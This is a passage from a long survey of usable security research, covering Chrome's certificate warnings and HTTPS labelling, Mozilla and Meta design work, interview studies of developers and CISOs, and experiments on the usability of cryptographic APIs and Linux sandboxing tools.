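Surveys of more than 1,800 people in the United States and Britain found no evidence that the name made people more comfortable logging in. The team also showed over 1,000 other people different ways of displaying the web address, and none helped them. In all, the team tried 14 designs without a significant effect.

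The experiment covered only one kind of attack, a fake site that is perfect apart from the missing company name. On a fake with an odd address, the missing name might have made someone look twice. The researchers also couldn't see whether people who weren't shown the name reacted in subtler ways, such as typing in a throwaway password. But companies were paying for protection against the perfect fake, and the name had failed to provide it. Chrome 77, released that September, moved the company's name out of the address bar and into a panel that opens on a click.

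Chrome was already making the ordinary lock less prominent. Up to Chrome 67, it showed a lock and the word "Secure" for encrypted sites. From Chrome 69 it showed only the lock, and the plan was to eventually show nothing. In their slides, Thompson and colleagues compared this to a car, which has a light for engine trouble but none for a healthy engine. Egelman had proposed the same pattern in his thesis ten years earlier.

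### The push for HTTPS

A browser can leave safe sites unmarked only if it marks the unsafe ones, and in 2014 those were too common to mark. According to SecurityWeek, Google suggested marking all HTTP sites that year, when half the traffic to its own services was unencrypted. Google (2016) announced a gradual plan in September 2016. Chrome began marking HTTP pages that asked for passwords or credit cards as "Not secure" in January 2017, and extended the label to every HTTP page in July 2018.

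The share of encrypted pages rose throughout. Google's *A milestone for Chrome security* (2018) reports that in the nearly two years since the announcement, protected traffic in Chrome on Android rose from 42% to 76%, and the number of the top 100 websites using HTTPS by default rose from 37 to 83. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) puts the overall share at 30–45% in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020.

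It is impossible to say how much of this the label caused, because no group of websites was exempt from it. More than half of the pages that desktop users loaded in Chrome were already encrypted by September 2016, before any page carried the label. Among other changes, Let's Encrypt was offering free certificates, which Boing Boing's *Chrome is about to start warning users that non-HTTPS sites are insecure* (2016) counts as part of the same movement. A 2018 study that Felt co-wrote found that whether a site had switched was associated with its hosting company and the cost of HTTPS, which supports the idea that price mattered. The label gave site owners a reason to switch, and free certificates made switching cheaper. The team can claim some credit for the result, and probably a lot for getting big sites to switch that could always have afforded a certificate.

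The share of page loads using HTTPS stopped rising after 2020. The few per cent still unencrypted amount to a great many page loads, and an attacker on the network needs only one. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, give three reasons why the "Not secure" label could not protect these loads. People overlook it. It never appears when an HTTP address immediately redirects to an encrypted one, although an attacker can intervene at that moment. And it appears only after the connection has been made, when the data is already exposed.

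In autumn 2026, with Chrome 154, the browser began to ask permission before opening an unencrypted public site. The team had offered this as an optional setting since 2022. Frequent prompts could teach people to dismiss them, so most of the design aims to limit how often they appear. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, reports that Chrome asks on the first visit to a site and again only if the user stays away for two weeks. Chrome does not ask about addresses on a home or office network, such as a router's settings page, where certificates are hard to get.

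The team made that exemption after looking at where the remaining HTTP traffic went. On Linux, 84% of page loads were encrypted, or nearly 97% excluding private addresses. Before the change, the team also contacted the companies behind most of the unencrypted traffic, many of which had never got round to switching. It tried the setting on a small percentage of users in Chrome 141, then on the more than one billion who had chosen stronger protection, and then on everyone. Nearly 95% of desktop users now see no such prompt in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more. These figures show how often the prompt interrupts people, but Google has not published how many people heed it.

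Google also plans to use the full-page certificate warning to speed up the move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. It announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will show the warning on any site whose certificate depends on an issuer's key of a particular type, ECDSA P-256. Site owners have three and a half months to get a new certificate. If the electricity company misses the date, customers trying to pay on the day their bill is due will see the warning even though no one is attacking them. Google can justify the pressure on security grounds, but each warning of this kind reduces the trust that the team spent years rebuilding.

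### Why the textbook advice failed

Felt gave her own explanation in a 2016 talk at a USENIX conference. The team had rebuilt Chrome's security interface to follow the accepted advice on usable security, and found this very hard in a browser with more than a billion users. In her slides, Felt grades the old and new certificate warnings against that advice.

| Advice | Old warning | New warning |
|---|---|---|
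| Non-technical language | F | A |
| Sixth-grade reading level | F | A |
| As brief as possible | B | A |
| Specific about risk | A | C |
| Enough information | A | D |
| Clear instruction | B | C |
| Attractive preferred choice | F | A |
| Unattractive other choice | F | A |

The first five rows can't all be A, because a short text can't explain who the attacker is, which data is at risk and how likely a false alarm is. Each recommendation was sensible, and most came from a study that had tested it, but a designer could not learn from the studies which one to give up. The advice the team consulted included Microsoft's NEAT, which has the same gap.

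The new warning got a lower grade for clear instruction because its text no longer told people outright not to proceed. Only the blue button conveyed that advice, yet adherence nearly doubled. Felt concluded that opinionated design works where text fails.

Her remedy was to test designs on real users. In *Why Is Usable Security Hard, and What Should We Do about it?*, posted to a mailing list of the Tor anonymity project, Spencer (2016) objected that numbers show that a design works but not why. This is a fair criticism of the 2014 experiment, which did not establish how much of the effect came from the blue button and how much from the hidden link. It is less fair to the later work, in which the team asked thousands of people for their reasons.

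A team that wants to work as Enamel did needs to own the code. Several of Enamel's best results came from changing the browser's behaviour rather than its wording, such as how long it stores a user's decision or whether it detects a wrong clock. An adviser who reviews dialogs could not have made those changes.

An embedded team also needs telemetry, and people who know how the product produces it. In 2013 the first count of Firefox's certificate warnings gave a clickthrough rate of only 4.3%, which would have suggested that almost everyone heeded them. But many of those warnings had appeared inside small frames within a page, where people might never have seen them. Akhawe and Felt noticed this, rewrote the counter and got 33%. Telemetry also reaches people whom laboratory studies miss. Felt (2016), in *New Challenges in Usable Security*, pointed out that until recently most research had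 focused on university students.

An embedded team also needs the authority to release its changes. The 2014 experiment ended on 24 July, and by 26 August the winning design was in the ordinary version of Chrome. University researchers, who lacked that authority, found that showing a company's name in the address bar did not help people spot fake sites. Browsers kept showing it until, about ten years later, a team that could remove it ran its own test.

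The same authority lets a company experiment on its users with little outside scrutiny. The Indiana researchers who sent forged emails to students had to satisfy a university ethics board, but Google reviewed its experiments on warnings only internally. The team started its trials on test versions of the browser, watched the results and was ready to stop any design that made people less careful. No design did, but if one had, only the people who designed it could have noticed.

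## Companies without a usable security team

Google and Microsoft each had a named usable security team that published its findings. At other vendors, designers and security engineers have done similar work alongside their other duties, and at some software companies nobody does it.

### Mozilla, Meta and Apple

In 2012, Larissa Co, a Firefox designer at Mozilla, set aside about a month to write guidelines for security and privacy features. Co called it a scoping project in *FX Privacy and Security Design I* and left field research on users for a later phase. The results included a website of principles and a postcard similar to the wallet card that Microsoft's advisers gave engineers. Co and a colleague attended SOUPS in 2013.

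The website, *A Guide to Crafting Meaningful Security and Privacy Experiences*, gives Co's explanation of why designers and security engineers needed common guidelines. Designers saw security features as unnecessary interruptions, while security engineers thought designers oversimplified security. They rarely developed a feature together, so each side criticised the other's finished work until they settled on something "somewhat safe, somewhat usable". The next security problem restarted the argument. On Mozilla's blog, Co wrote that the principles were already shaping two Firefox features, including one that runs plugins only when the user clicks on them. This is Co's own assessment of the features' design and doesn't cover what users did with them.

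Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019) describes a later redesign of Firefox's certificate warnings. About 3% of Firefox users saw a certificate warning on any given day, and nearly all of them got one of five messages. The post's author and the designer Bram Pitoyo rewrote these messages with Mozilla's security engineers. They made the safe choice a bright blue button marked "Go Back (Recommended)" and the other a grey button marked "Advanced". The redesign was follow-on work that borrowed heavily from papers by the Chrome team, which had once copied Firefox's warning for an experiment.

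In a usability test with eight people, Mozilla also found that the word "connection" confused participants, who thought their internet connection was at fault. Chrome's heading used the word, but Mozilla wrote one without it. Half the participants didn't notice the "Advanced" button or saw no reason to press it, and the designers moved advice about what to do onto the first screen.

A survey then compared the new messages with Firefox's old ones and Chrome's. Between 22% and 50% fewer people said they would try to ignore the new messages than the old ones. But survey answers can understate how often people click through, as *Crying Wolf* had suggested. Mozilla then ran a live test on Firefox users, found no significant harm to usage or retention, and released the new pages to everyone. The project's business goals were to keep people off unsafe sites and to keep them from switching browsers.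 The published result of the live test covers only the second goal, so it is unclear how many more people turned back.

Meta has a named research group, but its subject is broader than usable security. In *I’m a researcher — here’s why I work at Meta*, Farooq (2022) describes leading research on "integrity", Meta's word for fighting abuse, across Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Meta also researches account security. *Designing Account Security Across Our Apps* reports that people are twice as likely to recover a Facebook account if their contact details are up to date, although people who keep their details current may also be better at recovering accounts for other reasons.

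Meta's clearest published result comes from Facebook Protect, a programme that requires two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) for journalists, activists, political candidates and others whom attackers are likely to target. According to Meta's *Expanding Facebook Protect To More Countries* (2021), the company simplified enrolment, improved customer support and made the programme compulsory, and in early testing more than 90% of these groups adopted two-factor authentication within a month. About 4% of all Facebook's monthly users had adopted it, according to PYMNTS's *Facebook Will Mandate 2FA for High-Risk Users*. Because Meta made the three changes together, the result doesn't show how much the easier enrolment contributed. The requirement alone might have produced most of the increase, though without better support it could have locked more people out.

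The evidence on Apple comes from university studies of its privacy labels, and these studies can't show who designed the labels or whether anyone at Apple tested them before release.

### Twenty-five software professionals

Mozilla and Meta can afford to employ user researchers. Gutfleisch, Acar and colleagues looked at a wider range of companies in *How Does Usable Security (Not) End Up in Software Products?* (2022). They interviewed 25 developers, designers and architects for about 90 minutes each, covering 23 development projects or settings. They asked about each stage of a product's development, from the first conversations with the client through planning and construction to release. They did this once for usability and once for security, to find out who had made the decisions that affected both.

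The companies fell into four groups.

| Aware of usable security | What the company did | What one participant described |
|---|---|---|
| No | Little or no work with users, and few usability experts | An interface that developed without a designer, "like a plant grows" |
| No | Some work with users, with security a lower priority | Colleagues who accepted weaker security to make the product easier to use |
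| Yes | Little or no follow-through | A design post that stayed open for a very long time because the company wanted someone who also knew security |
| Yes | Follow-through, with subject experts and feedback from users | A belief that software should make as many security decisions as possible for the user |

Some companies were aware of the problem but did little about it. Five of them focused strongly on security and had dedicated security experts, but only one company in the group had a designer actively involved, and none had specific measures for usability testing or user research.

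Developers often did not decide whether a product got security or usability work. Some customers budgeted only for the main functions, so there was no money for either before coding began. Eight participants mentioned a lack of budget, eight an attitude that functions come first, and ten a lack of time. Others described designers and developers who barely understood each other or did not talk at all.

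Misconceptions also contributed. One participant blamed login problems on users' lack of technical skill and said the team could do nothing about them. Yet the same participant said management's most important request was for easy-to-use software, because it had to compete.

In the few positive cases, customers or managers demanded usability, often as a business goal. Security and design experts talked to each other regularly, and at least one person worked to keep them talking. Gutfleisch and colleagues found that this person did not have to be an official "usable security champion". One team included its designers in threat modelling, in which engineers list ways someone might attack a product. Co had similarly wanted Mozilla's designers and engineers to work together from the start.

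### Security managers who buy the software

A company that uses software but doesn't make it also affects how hard security is, through its rules and settings. In large organisations these are the job of the chief information security officer (CISO). *Employees Who Don't Accept the Time Security Takes Are Not Aware Enough* (Hielscher, Menges and colleagues, 2023) is based on five workshops held between November 2021 and July 2022 with 30 CISOs in Switzerland, whose organisations had from 220 to 100,000 employees. The researchers explained the main ideas of usable security and took notes on more than 25 hours of discussion.

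All the CISOs ran some kind of security awareness training, although they doubted that it changed behaviour. *What Keeps People Secure is That They Met The Security Team* (Hielscher and Parkin, 2024) reports that such campaigns cost organisations billions of dollars a year. The CISOs preferred phishing simulations, in which a company sends its own staff fake phishing emails and counts who clicks. They defended the simulations even after one of the researchers presented evidence that they don't make people better at spotting phishing. The click counts gave the CISOs something to show their superiors. One said that asking for employees' time got nowhere, but showing the simulation figures worked.

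The researchers also asked how long employees spent each day on authentication, such as logging in. The answers ranged from zero to 15 minutes, and most of the CISOs admitted that they had never thought about how much friction authentication caused. Some disliked the question. One said that an employee who didn't accept spending this time needed more awareness training, a reply that gave the paper its title. None of the 30 described a measure that would make employees' security tasks easier.

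Lack of power explains part of this. The CISOs could not make team leaders set aside time for training, and most said their boards wanted to spend as little as possible. CISOs can simplify policies and settings, but they depend on vendors to simplify products. The CISOs' beliefs also mattered. Some thought security was already easy enough for employees, and one called automation dangerous because it takes responsibility away from them.

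The workshops also tested whether explaining the research to practitioners changes their minds. At the first one, the researchers argued against blaming users, as Adams and Sasse had in 1999, but CISOs still called employees the "weakest link" at every later workshop. Hielscher and colleagues concluded that practitioners need concrete tools, and coaching while they apply them.

### Persuading whoever has the power

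Simon Parkin of Delft University of Technology, a co-author of the workshop study, argues in *When User Needs Meet Power* (2025) that researchers go wrong before they reach practitioners, by presenting usability improvements as benefits that everyone wants and assuming that somebody with enough money and influence will adopt them. But a company or regulator usually puts something else first, such as cost or compliance, and may ignore the proposal or adopt only the convenient part. For example, some organisations that were advised to stop making people change their passwords regularly only lengthened the interval. The manager then considers the matter closed, but the user still has to deal with the rest of the problem.

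Parkin therefore advises researchers to assume that users come second and to plan for it. He adapts the premortem, an exercise in which a team imagines its project has already failed and asks why. After a usability study, the researcher writes down the risk to users and the smallest change that would still remove it. The researcher then assumes that the person or organisation responsible for making the change will refuse, and lists their likely reasons. Depending on those reasons, the researcher might attach the change to a planned replacement of the system, approach a regulator, help users directly, or find a way around whoever refused. Afterwards, someone has to check whether the change survived intact.

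Password managers, one of Parkin's cases, illustrate this reasoning. People can't remember a different strong password for every account. Website owners could reduce the load, but suppose they refuse. Another password is little trouble for an owner because the user has to remember it, and no single owner can reduce the total without the others. Owners would mainly worry about rules so strict that customers preferred a competitor's site. Explaining the limits of human memory to them would not change these incentives, so the remaining solutions are those that don't need their agreement. A password manager is one, because it stores the user's passwords without any change by the websites. Parkin calls this approach adversarial usability, although he isn't sure that the makers of password managers saw it that way. Passkeys, a newer replacement for passwords, need websites to cooperate, and their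 adoption has been slower.

Parkin chose this case knowing how it turned out, and he doesn't claim it shows that the method can predict anything. A premortem in 1999 might have produced the same reasons but a different solution.

A more serious objection is that his approach lets powerful companies set the research agenda. Researchers who fit every proposal to a company's priorities may stop proposing what the company doesn't want. Mozilla's live test, which published a result about retention, shows how a business goal can influence what gets measured. Parkin himself notes that powerful organisations often control the outcome of joint projects, and that researchers who speak for users can reinforce the idea that users are incapable.

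Parkin advises researchers to decide in advance what they won't negotiate, but his own example shows how hard that is. Sasse's research had supported allowing ten login attempts instead of three. Parkin suggests a researcher might accept that the added risk of a higher limit is a fair concern, but refuse to go below five. Five is only an illustration, and a researcher would need to know how much of the benefit of ten attempts remains at five before calling it a minimum.

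Whether it's possible to go around a company also depends on who the users are. Anyone can install a password manager at home, but nurses who share a hospital computer can't replace its login system. They depend on the hospital, its supplier or a regulator, and regulation takes years. The objection is therefore strongest for people at work. But managers already decide what employees have to put up with, and a researcher who refuses to bargain with them doesn't change that.

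### How common these conditions are

Ten of the 25 software professionals mentioned a lack of time, but that 40% is not a reliable estimate of the share of companies with the problem. Even a random sample of that size would give a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 59%, and this sample was not random. Gutfleisch and colleagues found people through professional networks, social media and the freelance website Upwork. The count may also leave out people who were short of time but didn't bring it up in conversation.

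The Swiss workshops had a similar limit. The organisers invited 92 CISOs, 53 of whom never replied, and everyone who came was already interested in the subject. Those who stayed away may care less about friction, which would make the problem worse than the workshops suggest, but the study doesn't show whether they do. The researchers took notes instead of recording and couldn't always tell who was speaking, so words like "most" and "some" in their results are approximate.

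Interviews are better at showing how a problem arises than how often it occurs. One company that has security experts and knows about usable security but does no user testing is enough to show that awareness doesn't always lead to action. Anonymous interviews also reveal failures that a company would be unlikely to describe on its blog. Measuring how common these failures are would require a survey of companies chosen at random. Much of the preparation for that survey is done, because *Replication Package* (Gutfleisch, Klemmer and colleagues, 2021) contains the questionnaire, the interview guide and the categories used to sort the answers.

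## Treating developers as the users

Developers affect how easy security is for other people, but they also use security software themselves. Suppose the electricity company offers an app as well as a website. When a certificate check fails, a browser warns the customer, but an app's response depends on the developer's code. If that code accepts any certificate, the customer sees no warning, and an attacker on the network can read the card number. One developer's mistake puts everyone who installs the app at risk.

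### Experts left out

In its early years the field mostly studied people who knew little about computers. William Yurcik criticized this at the 2004 workshop at Rutgers, and Chiasson, Biddle and Somayaji made the same criticism in *Even Experts Deserve Usable Security* (2007), a paper for a workshop held with SOUPS. They wrote that designers put little effort into interfaces for administrators because administrators are advanced users. Many administrators had no interface for monitoring security and adapted tools built to watch network performance. Most papers proposing new intrusion detection systems barely mentioned a user interface.

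In 2007, Chiasson and colleagues proposed ten guidelines. Some extend Whitten and Tygar's definition of usable security software, but others apply mainly to experts. For example, administrators should be able to undo a security decision, because a patch can make a system unstable. They should also be able to move between an overview and the underlying detail, an idea borrowed from the design of power plant controls. The guidelines were untested, but the problem they addressed has lasted. The 2025 SOUPS programme includes an interview study of 18 people who protect industrial control systems. They often struggled to work out what had caused an alarm, which is one of the tasks that designers should support under the guidelines.

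Unlike administrators, most developers do not have security as their main job. A developer building a payment screen is as much an unmotivated user of security features as the customer who will pay through it.

### The argument of Green and Smith

Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University and Matthew Smith of the University of Bonn argued for treating developers as users in a 2015 talk, *Developers Are Users Too*, and a 2016 article, *Developers are Not the Enemy!*. The article's title echoes Adams and Sasse's and reverses that of a 2008 paper, *The developer is the enemy*. In that paper, Glenn Wurster and Paul van Oorschot advised security specialists to assume that developers will neglect security unless someone rewards or forces them. Like Green and Smith, they also wanted secure tools to be easier and more attractive to use.

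Green and Smith argued that many recent security incidents came from mistakes by developers, not end users. People who design cryptographic libraries (ready-made code for encryption) tend to assume developers are experts who should know better, but an ordinary software engineer can't be expected to know all the pitfalls of cryptography. Green and Smith therefore wanted library designers to treat ordinary developers, rather than cryptographers, as their main customers.

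Their target was the application programming interface (API), the set of commands through which a program uses a library. A confusing dialog box misleads the people who see it, but a confusing API can put the same flaw into every product built on it. Manuel Egele and colleagues had already examined more than 11,000 Android apps that used cryptography and found at least one of six common errors in nearly 90% of them. Individual carelessness is a poor explanation for so many developers making the same few errors. Sarah Nadi and colleagues had read 100 popular questions about Java cryptography on a programming forum and traced most of the problems to complicated APIs, which suggests that a shared lack of knowledge was not the main cause either.

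Green and Smith made ten recommendations, which Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg's *Usable Crypto APIs* summarises. The most ambitious is to build cryptography into ordinary commands, so that most developers never use a cryptographic API. When developers do need one, it should be powerful enough for the job, easy to learn without expertise, and usable without documentation. It should fit the way they already work and lead to code that is easy to read and update. Defaults should be safe, and misuse should cause a visible error.

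The last two recommendations, a testing mode and help with messages to end users, are less obvious. Developers need a testing mode because they can reasonably want weaker security while trying out unfinished software. The library should help with messages because a developer who doesn't understand what went wrong can't explain it to a customer. Microsoft's advisers had tried to solve that problem by giving engineers a card.

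### Where Android developers look for help

In *You Get Where You're Looking for*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2016) tested another possible cause of insecure code, the places where developers look for help. As they explain in a magazine article (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017), they asked 54 people to add features to an unfinished Android app that recorded how much time its user spent in different places. They divided the participants into four groups of 13 or 14. One group could consult only Android's official documentation, another only Stack Overflow (a site where programmers answer one another's questions), and another only two books. The last group could use the books and anything on the web.

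Participants had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks, and the instructions did not mention security. Each task had a secure solution and an insecure one that also worked. The team had checked that all the sources contained a secure answer. One task was to make a button dial a support number. A developer can open the phone's dialler with the number filled in, which needs no special permission, or have the app place the call itself, which requires the user to grant one. Another task involved a server whose certificate named the wrong address, much like the problem in the electricity company's app.

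| Allowed source | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 |
| Two books | 37 | 27 | 10 |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 10 |

Acar and colleagues concluded that official documentation is secure but hard to use, while Stack Overflow is easy to use but often leads to insecure code. The group given official documentation and the group given Stack Overflow each produced 18 secure solutions. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 insecure ones, while people with the official documentation mostly got stuck. Getting stuck is better for security only if the feature stays unfinished, which is rare at work. People who could choose their sources often began with the official documentation and copied code from Stack Overflow as time ran out.

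The books did best, but only one person in the free-choice group opened one.

The team also read the Stack Overflow pages that participants had visited. Of the 41 relevant pages, 20 contained code ready to copy. On ten of those 20, all the code was insecure, and only three of the ten explained the danger. Some of the code made an app accept every certificate. Participants sometimes recognized the risk, and one remarked "I know this is a very bad idea" before using such a snippet. But in 79% of tasks, participants didn't mention security while thinking aloud.

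Most participants were students, which limits what the experiment shows about professionals. The 14 who worked or had recently worked as programmers produced slightly more working code than the others, but it was no more secure. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer and colleagues found security-related code from the site in apps on Google Play, Android's app store.

### One line of code and five decisions

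Poor advice does less damage if developers have fewer decisions to get wrong. These two lines of Python both encrypt a message with a secret key. The first uses PyCrypto, then the most popular general cryptographic library for Python. The second uses cryptography.io, a newer library designed to be easier to use.

```python
ciphertext = AES.new(key).encrypt(message)      # PyCrypto
ciphertext = Fernet(key).encrypt(message)       # cryptography.io
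```

The lines look almost the same, and both run without a warning if the message has a suitable length. But the first is insecure, because PyCrypto fills in unsafe defaults for whatever the developer leaves out. AES, the encryption standard in the first line, works on blocks of 16 bytes. PyCrypto's default mode encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks are still identical after encryption. In a payroll file that stores each salary in its own block, an intruder who can't read the salaries can still see which employees earn the same.

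To use PyCrypto safely, the developer has to make five decisions that cryptography.io makes automatically.

| Decision | With PyCrypto | With cryptography.io |
|---|---|---|
| Which algorithm to use | Developer chooses, and some options are weak | Built in |
| How to link the blocks (the mode) | Developer chooses, and the default is unsafe | Built in |
| Which starting value to use, so that equal messages look different | Developer supplies it, and the default is unsafe | Random each time |
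| How to fill up the last block | Developer writes the code | Built in |
| How to detect tampering | Developer writes the code | Built in |

Other simple libraries leave a little more to the developer. PyNaCl, a Python version of the NaCl library, makes the same choices, but the version available in 2016 left the developer one decision instead of five, which was to supply a nonce, a value that must never repeat under the same key.

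### Five Python libraries

By 2016 several cryptographic libraries were advertised as easier to use, but nobody had tested whether they led to more secure code. *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), by Acar, Backes and colleagues, tested five of them. The team, which now included Simson Garfinkel, emailed more than 52,000 Python programmers who had shared code on GitHub. Of these, 1,571 agreed to take part and 256 finished with valid answers.

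Each participant got one library at random and either two tasks using a single secret key or three using a public and private key pair. They wrote and ran their code in a web browser. Unlike the Android experiment, this one made the need for security clear, because the imaginary app was for volunteers gathering evidence of pollution and child labour in dangerous places, where someone might seize and hack their devices. Two reviewers scored every solution, first on whether it worked and then on whether it was secure.

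The table compares each library with PyCrypto on the single-key tasks. Odds are successes divided by failures, so a figure of 2 means twice PyCrypto's odds, not twice its success rate.

| Library | Designed for ease of use | Odds that the code worked | Odds that working code was secure | Usability score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | No | 1 | 1 | 63.9 |
| M2Crypto | No | 0.26 | 2.20 (not significant) | 33.9 |
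| cryptography.io | Yes | 1.68 (not significant) | 19.34 | 67.2 |
| Keyczar | Yes | 0.10 | 24.54 | 40.8 |
| PyNaCl | Yes | 1.58 (not significant) | 11.29 | 67.2 |

The three libraries designed for ease of use led to much more secure code. If, for example, 20% of working PyCrypto solutions were secure, the odds would be one to four, and an odds ratio of 24.54 would raise them to about six to one, or 86%.

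Of the 41 people who encrypted a message with PyCrypto, 17 chose a weak algorithm, 23 used a weak mode and 29 used a fixed or empty starting value. Many made more than one of these errors. Nobody who used cryptography.io, Keyczar or PyNaCl for the task made any of them, because these libraries did not offer those choices.

Keyczar, a Google library, gave developers the best odds of writing secure code but was the hardest to use. Its documentation was an 11-page report with a few short examples, and it had no public command for creating a key from within a program. Participants completed only 23 of 91 tasks with it. They completed 18 of those securely, which is 78% of the completed tasks but only about 20% of all 91. Many participants dropped out, so those who completed a task with Keyczar may have been unusually skilled or persistent. A developer who gives up on Keyczar may well turn to PyCrypto,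 where the odds of writing secure code are worse.

Participants using the simpler libraries made mistakes where the design gave them no help. PyNaCl had no command for turning a password into an encryption key, which participants needed in order to store their keys safely, and 17 of the 29 people using it for the single-key tasks invented an insecure method. Ten of the 39 using cryptography.io copied its example but replaced a random value with a fixed one, perhaps because the documentation did not explain why the value had to be random. Checking a certificate was the hardest task. Only 22.4% of the participants who tried it wrote code that worked, and none of that code was secure.

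After the tasks, participants saw their code again and rated its security. In 78 of the 396 working solutions (19.7%), the code was insecure but the participant believed it was secure. Acar and colleagues tested factors including the library used and a background in security, and found none that reliably predicted this error. These results undermine any remedy that relies on developers noticing that they need help, such as a separate website for security questions.

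The experiment compares whole libraries, so it can't fully separate the effect of an API's design from the effects of its documentation and the advice that surrounds it. For example, nine of the 11 PyCrypto users who protected a stored key with DES, an obsolete algorithm, named blog posts or Stack Overflow answers that contained insecure code. Examples using DES were among the first Google results for encryption with PyCrypto. *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security* (Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags, 2021) later studied how Google ranks secure and insecure examples, and proposed changing the order. Developers would then find better code without having to think about security, but only a search company can make that change.

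### Removing the insecure choice

Some designers try to make an interface safe by construction, so that developers either can't write the insecure version or must deliberately bypass the normal route to do so. Web frameworks, which supply the common parts of a website, provide some evidence that this works. Matthew Finifter, David Wagner and Lutz Prechelt compared web applications that different teams had built to the same specification. Automatic framework protections improved security, but developers easily forgot protections they had to switch on themselves.

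In 2018 Google announced Tink, a newer cryptographic library. A developer picks a ready-made key type, and Tink supplies the algorithm, mode and random values when it encrypts a message. It also handles key management, the weak point of the simpler libraries in the experiment. Developers can still save a key unencrypted, but only by using a command with "cleartext" in its name, which code reviewers can search for. Chrome's certificate warning likewise allows the unsafe choice but requires an explicit step to make it.

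Android changed in a similar way. Its standard certificate check was sound, but developers replaced it with code that accepted any certificate, often to connect to a test server. In 2013 a team led by Sascha Fahl, later a co-author of both experiments, proposed that developers declare such exceptions in a configuration instead of writing their own checks. Android 7, released in 2016, introduced a settings file for this purpose. A developer can use it to trust a test certificate only in the debugging version of an app, so the exception doesn't reach customers. This resembles the testing mode that Green and Smith recommended the same year. Google Play also began to reject apps containing code that accepted any certificate.

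Under this arrangement, many developers don't have to deal with encryption. Hermann, Peldszus and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people from 15 companies for *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features*. A developer in logistics said that encryption hardly came up because the team imported a library that made secure connections for them, which is Green and Smith's first recommendation in practice. However, many of the others struggled to configure security libraries safely, and 22 of the 26 said that security mattered but came after functionality.

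Removing choices can also go too far. In *Philosophies of Cryptographic Libraries*, Gaynor (2024) asks whether a library should protect its users from themselves or offer "power tools" that can produce bad outcomes. A developer who has to read files that an old system encrypted with DES needs a library that supports DES. If a strict library leaves out DES, the developer will find a more permissive one and may keep using it for new work.

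The designers of cryptography.io tried to serve both groups with a simple layer called "recipes" and a detailed one called "hazmat". The name "hazmat", short for hazardous materials, warns developers about the danger but doesn't tell them how to avoid it. In the Python experiment, participants did well on the single-key tasks, which they could mostly do with recipes, and much worse on the key-pair tasks, which needed hazmat.

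### Seven experts and a Linux sandbox

Developers also have to use security tools other than cryptography, such as sandboxes. A sandbox limits what a program can do, so that an attacker who takes it over gains as little as possible. On Linux, developers can build one with seccomp, which restricts a program's system calls. These are requests to the core of the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (2024) reports that fewer than 1% of the packages in four open-source operating systems directly used seccomp or one of four similar tools. Many more used them indirectly, through other software.

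In *Playing in the Sandbox* (SOUPS 2025), Alhindi and Hallett investigated why so few people use sandboxing tools. They asked seven developers with seccomp experience to sandbox an application and got seven different sandboxes. Some allowed more system calls than the program needed, and many of the developers' difficulties came from the complexity of the calls themselves.

Seccomp, which limits the system calls a Linux program can make, has the translation problem that Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975. Developers think of a program as printing a line or reading a settings file, but seccomp works with individual system calls. Linux has more than 300 of them, and printing one line can involve several. If the developer blocks one that the program needs, the program may crash. The easiest fix is to allow more calls, and a list that is too long causes no visible problem. OpenBSD has a simpler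 tool called pledge, in which a single word permits a group of related calls, such as those for basic input and output.

Seven people are too few to estimate how often developers get sandboxes wrong. But all seven already knew the tool, so there is little reason to expect newcomers to do better.

Alhindi and Hallett also asked participants what they would prefer. Some wanted to sandbox a particular function, so that the restrictions would sit beside the code they applied to. Alhindi and colleagues then designed *Threadbox* (2025), a sandbox that builds on these findings and aims to simplify both the rules and debugging.

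The platform can also apply a sandbox for the developer. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, can automatically apply seccomp profiles to the programs it runs. According to its tutorial, *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp*, it can be hard to identify which privileges a program needs. A ready-made profile spares most developers that work, but because it has to suit many programs, it will usually allow more than any one of them needs.

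### Whether practice followed the research

Several of the best products came before the experiments. Keyczar, NaCl and cryptography.io all existed when Acar's team tested them, and their designers had thought of leaving developers fewer decisions without needing a controlled study. Tink appeared after the experiments and avoids several of the problems they identified, but Google had been working on simple cryptographic libraries since Keyczar and could have learned the same lessons from its own engineers. Android's settings file is more likely to have come from academic research, because it closely resembles the proposal Fahl's team had published three years earlier. The resemblance doesn't prove influence, though, and Google had its own reasons to act, since insecure apps were a problem for its store.

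The clearest links between these studies are the researchers who worked on more than one. Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid presented a study at SOUPS in 2019 that compared Green and Smith's principles with more than 2,400 Stack Overflow questions about seven cryptographic libraries. They found 17 kinds of usability problem and four areas in which the libraries did not follow the principles. Hallett later co-wrote the seccomp study. In *A Stitch in Time*, Acar, Backes and Fahl worked with Nguyen, Wermke and colleagues on FixDroid, a tool that helps Android developers write secure code by giving them advice as they work, without their having to search for it.

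People and money also link this work to the field's earlier institutions. Michelle Mazurek, a co-author of both experiments, came from Cranor's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, according to the biography for her talk *You Get Where You're Looking for*. Before the work on Chrome's warnings, Felt and colleagues found that a third of the Android apps they examined asked for more permissions than they needed. The US standards agency NIST helped pay for both experiments, and the German research ministry supported the one on Python. The University of Maryland notes NIST's support for the Android study.

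The research contributed a test with ordinary developers, which the library designers had lacked. Adam Shostack, writing on the Shostack + Friends Blog, was not surprised that usability testing had revealed serious problems even in libraries whose makers had thought about usability. Keyczar's designers had removed the dangerous choices but left developers without a documented way to create a key in their own code, a problem they could have discovered by watching a few programmers try.

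## Which institutions made follow-on work happen

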